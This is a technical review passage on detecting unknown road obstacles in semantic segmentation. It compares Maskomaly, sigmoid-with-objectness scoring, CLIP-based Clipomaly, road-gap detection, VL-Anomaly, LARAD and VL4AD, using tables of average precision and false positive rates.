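Rejection by all (RbA) fails if a region predicted as a known class covers the unknown object. In *Maskomaly*, Ackermann and Sakaridis (2023) found that this happened to more than half of the unknown pixels on Lost & Found. Their method therefore combines two maps from an unmodified Mask2Former with a larger Swin-L encoder. One map marks pixels that no known-class region covers with high confidence, much as RbA does. The other marks pixels inside masks that tend to cover unknown objects. Ordinary training on Cityscapes already produces these masks, but the standard output discards them.

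On Road Anomaly, the first map had an average precision of 45.3% and the second 46.0%. Combining the two maps and correcting for borders raised this to 63.2%. Treating certain masks of ambiguous ground as known raised it further to 70.9%.

Ackermann and Sakaridis call Maskomaly zero-shot because it involves no training on anomalies, but they picked the useful masks by checking which ones overlapped anomalies in the ten labelled validation images of SegmentMeIfYouCan. With those masks, the method reached an average precision of 93.4% on that benchmark's anomaly track. When Yan and Elger ran Maskomaly themselves, it reached 88.5% on the benchmark's obstacle validation images but only 17.2% on Lost & Found.

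### Separate yes-or-no outputs

A per-pixel network can also do without the softmax. Noguchi and colleagues gave DeepLabV3+ a sigmoid output for each class, so a pixel can score low on all 19, and multiplied the chances that each class is absent:

$$S = p_{\text{object}} \prod_{k=1}^{19} (1 - p_k)$$

The factor $p_{\text{object}}$ comes from an extra output trained to be high on all foreground classes, such as cars and traffic signals. Suppose a crate and an odd-looking cloud both have a product of 0.7. If $p_{\text{object}}$ is 0.8 for the crate and 0.02 for the cloud, their final scores are 0.56 and 0.014.

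This experiment separates the effect of the sigmoid from that of objectness, because the softmax scores come from the same type of network with the same ResNet-50 encoder. No method in the table was trained on outliers.

| Score | Original Lost & Found (%) | Fishyscapes Lost & Found, validation (%) | Road Anomaly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 39.6 / 19.5 | 7.9 / 30.6 | 17.1 / 70.9 |
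| Max logit | 53.1 / 16.4 | 12.6 / 30.7 | 18.6 / 68.0 |
| Sigmoids only | 34.0 / 29.5 | 32.2 / 43.9 | 23.3 / 72.7 |
| Sigmoids with objectness | 81.5 / 3.9 | 25.9 / 27.9 | 48.4 / 44.2 |

Removing the softmax raised average precision on two of the three test sets and lowered it on the third, and the false positive rate was higher than with entropy on all three. The large gains came from objectness. If the requirement that probabilities add up to one were the main cause of the failure, dropping it should have helped more consistently.

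Sigmoids can make the borders between familiar classes look unfamiliar. Where road and sidewalk both score 0.5, the product is 0.25, which can be high compared with clear road. Noguchi and colleagues gave border pixels extra weight in the loss to counter this. Merging the 19 classes into seven raised average precision on Fishyscapes from 25.9% to 32.4%, because the network no longer had to distinguish between rare, similar classes.

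### Finding an object and naming it

CLIP learned from 400 million pictures and their accompanying text to place matching images and words close together in one space of vectors. Clipomaly, the system that Reichard, Brasch and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly Segmentation*, describe, uses a version of CLIP fine-tuned for segmentation on Cityscapes. It works in four steps:

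1. Compare the image vector at each location with the text vectors of the 19 class names, and compute softmax entropy from the similarities.
2. Rescale the entropy within the image, take the highest and lowest tenths as starting points for "unknown" and "known", and divide the image with an algorithm called graph cut.
3. Collect candidate names from a dictionary or from RAM, an image-tagging model, and choose the one that best matches the unknown region.
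4. Add that name to the 19 and segment the image again. Pixels that receive the new name count as unknown.

The first step uses the same softmax entropy that does badly in ordinary networks, but it behaves differently here because similarities lie between −1 and 1. Even a perfect match with one class and a perfect mismatch with the other 18 would give a confidence of only 0.29. This narrow range acts like a very high softmax temperature, making the score depend on the similarities to all the classes, not just the two highest. So the improvement may come from the score as well as from CLIP's features.

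With names from RAM, average precision on Road Anomaly was 84.7%. It fell to 76.5% with the dictionary, which is lighter and so more practical in a car. Mean IoU on the known Cityscapes classes fell only slightly, from 69.8% to 69.6%. That is about 12 points below the Mask2Former network in the RbA experiments.

### Road layout and region proposals

Three systems from 2026 add other kinds of evidence. Yan and Elger start with the Mask2Former query that finds the road. They fill in the outline of its mask, treat any gaps inside as candidate obstacles, and check each one with CLIP. The system treats a candidate as known if CLIP assigns it to a Cityscapes class with a confidence above 0.8, and marks it as an anomaly otherwise. Average precision on Lost & Found rose from Maskomaly's 17.2% to 67.4%, and to 75.0% with general prompts such as "an unexpected object on the road". On Road Anomaly,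 the gain was only two points. The method needs a gap in the road mask, so it doesn't help with obstacles that the mask covers completely.

*Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VL-Anomaly, which trains extra layers to bring Mask2Former's features closer to CLIP's text vectors for the known classes. Its score combines the segmenter's confidence, the match between local features and class names, and the match between the whole image and each name, with fixed weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. On Lost & Found, its average precision was 69.5%, compared with 46.0% for a similar system without text, but its false positive rate was also higher, at 8.4% compared with 4.4%. The two systems were nearly equal on Road Anomaly. He, Tang and colleagues acknowledge adjusting the weights by hand using several datasets.

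In *LARAD*, Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) focus on objects that are normal beside a road but dangerous in the middle of it, such as rubbish bins. They moved such objects from the background of Cityscapes images onto the road to make more than 6,000 training images. Their network adds a second set of queries, which can attend only to patches where one minus the largest class score exceeds 0.1. The old confidence score therefore helps determine where these queries attend, but it isn't essential, since average precision on Road Anomaly fell only from 94.1% to 93.3% without it. Average precision was 92.1% without the misplaced objects, so most of LARAD's performance comes from other sources.

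The next table uses the same measures as before.

| System | Encoder and pretraining data | Outlier training | Anomalies (%) | Obstacles (%) | Road Anomaly (%) | Lost & Found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maskomaly | Swin-L, ImageNet | None | 93.4 / 6.9 | 88.5 / 2.8 | 70.9 / 11.9 | 17.2 / 35.7 |
| Clipomaly with RAM | CLIP ViT-B/16, web images and text | None | 92.2 / 8.8 | – | 84.7 / 14.9 | – |
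| Road gaps with CLIP | Swin-L, ImageNet; CLIP, web images and text | None | 92.8 / 2.9 | 93.2 / 0.4 | 75.3 / 28.9 | 67.4 / 11.2 |
| VL-Anomaly | ResNet-50, ImageNet; CLIP ViT-L, web images and text | COCO objects | 95.1 / 3.5 | 91.0 / 0.6 | 79.2 / 12.9 | 69.5 / 8.4 |
| LARAD | DINOv2 ViT-Large, internet-scale images | Synthetic anomalies | 96.6 / 2.5 | 90.6 / 0.1 | 94.1 / 4.0 | 77.8 / 11.6 |

Small differences between rows mean little. The road-gap system's scores on the first two tracks come from the 10 and 30 public validation images, not the hidden test sets. Maskomaly's obstacle score also comes from public validation images. Half of the 60 Road Anomaly images also appear in the anomaly track's test set, so those two columns overlap.

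### Unfamiliar to which part of the system?

For a network trained mainly on Cityscapes, it was reasonable to treat objects outside the dataset's 19 classes as unfamiliar, although even ImageNet pretraining made this imperfect. A cow isn't in those classes, but it is hardly unfamiliar to a network that starts from CLIP. Clipomaly, for example, can label an elephant "Indian elephant". Reichard and colleagues acknowledge that any knowledge of unknown objects comes indirectly from CLIP's web-scale pretraining.

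The label "no outlier training" can also apply to a model that has trained on much more than driving scenes. *VL4AD* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2024) uses a frozen CLIP encoder pretrained on two billion image-text pairs. Its decoder trains first on COCO, with COCO's own labels, and then on Cityscapes. Many other methods take their outliers from COCO.

VL4AD still depends heavily on its list of classes, as one of its failures shows. The system labelled caravans as trucks with low uncertainty, which gave it an extremely high false positive rate on the anomaly track. When Zhong and colleagues added "caravan" to the list, without retraining, the false positive rate fell by a factor of 25 and average precision rose by 10.4 points.

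Suppose a segmenter gives a caravan a logit of 8 for truck and 0 for each of the other 18 classes. Truck gets a probability of 0.99. If we add a caravan class with a logit of 10, truck drops to 0.12, although the image and its features haven't changed. The features did distinguish the two vehicles, but the segmenter made the mistake because it divided the probability among classes that didn't include caravan. Better features are therefore not always enough to prevent this kind of mistake.

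However, the repair depends on having the right word. Zhong and colleagues took their extra words from the class names of the test datasets, and the names from Road Anomaly gave no such boost on Lost & Found. A car would need a list prepared in advance. *Open-Vocabulary Domain Generalization in Urban-Scene Segmentation* (2026) uses such a list, adding 150 general concepts to the 19 classes.

Whether a system stops for a cow because it recognises cows or because it notices something strange affects what it is likely to miss, even if the difference doesn't matter to the driver at the time. A high score on animals and caravans is weak evidence that the system would notice twisted wreckage with no common name, or a kind of vehicle that appeared after its pretraining. Testing that would require objects absent from the pretraining data, which are hard to find when the data comes from much of the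 web.

### What these systems still miss

RbA's errors look much like those of older networks. In examples shown by Nayal and colleagues, their network labels tractors and boats as cars or trucks, and distant animals as pedestrians. It also confidently labels a toy car on the road as a car. That label is arguably right, but a small car in an image could be a nearby toy or a distant real car, and the network may need depth information to tell them apart.

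Very small obstacles remain difficult for LARAD. Mu and colleagues attribute its weaker result on Lost & Found to its reliance on layout. They also show false alarms on a carriage and on distant mountains, neither of which resembled its training scenes. In one example, Clipomaly flags a puddle along with a fox.

Night performance is harder to judge. Nayal and colleagues show examples in darkness and bad weather where RbA raises fewer false alarms than PEBAL, but they don't report a separate score for those conditions. The benchmarks also measure only whether a system finds unknown objects, not whether it would reject a night sky it had labelled as building.

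Running time could also be a problem. VL-Anomaly processes 6.7 images per second, compared with 8.3 for the system it builds on. Mu and colleagues list 5.5 per second for RbA and 13.8 for LARAD, measured on different graphics cards. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 2.5 metres between images at RbA's speed and 1 metre at LARAD's. The sigmoid network of Noguchi and colleagues takes 15.6 milliseconds per image, during which the car travels about 20 centimetres.
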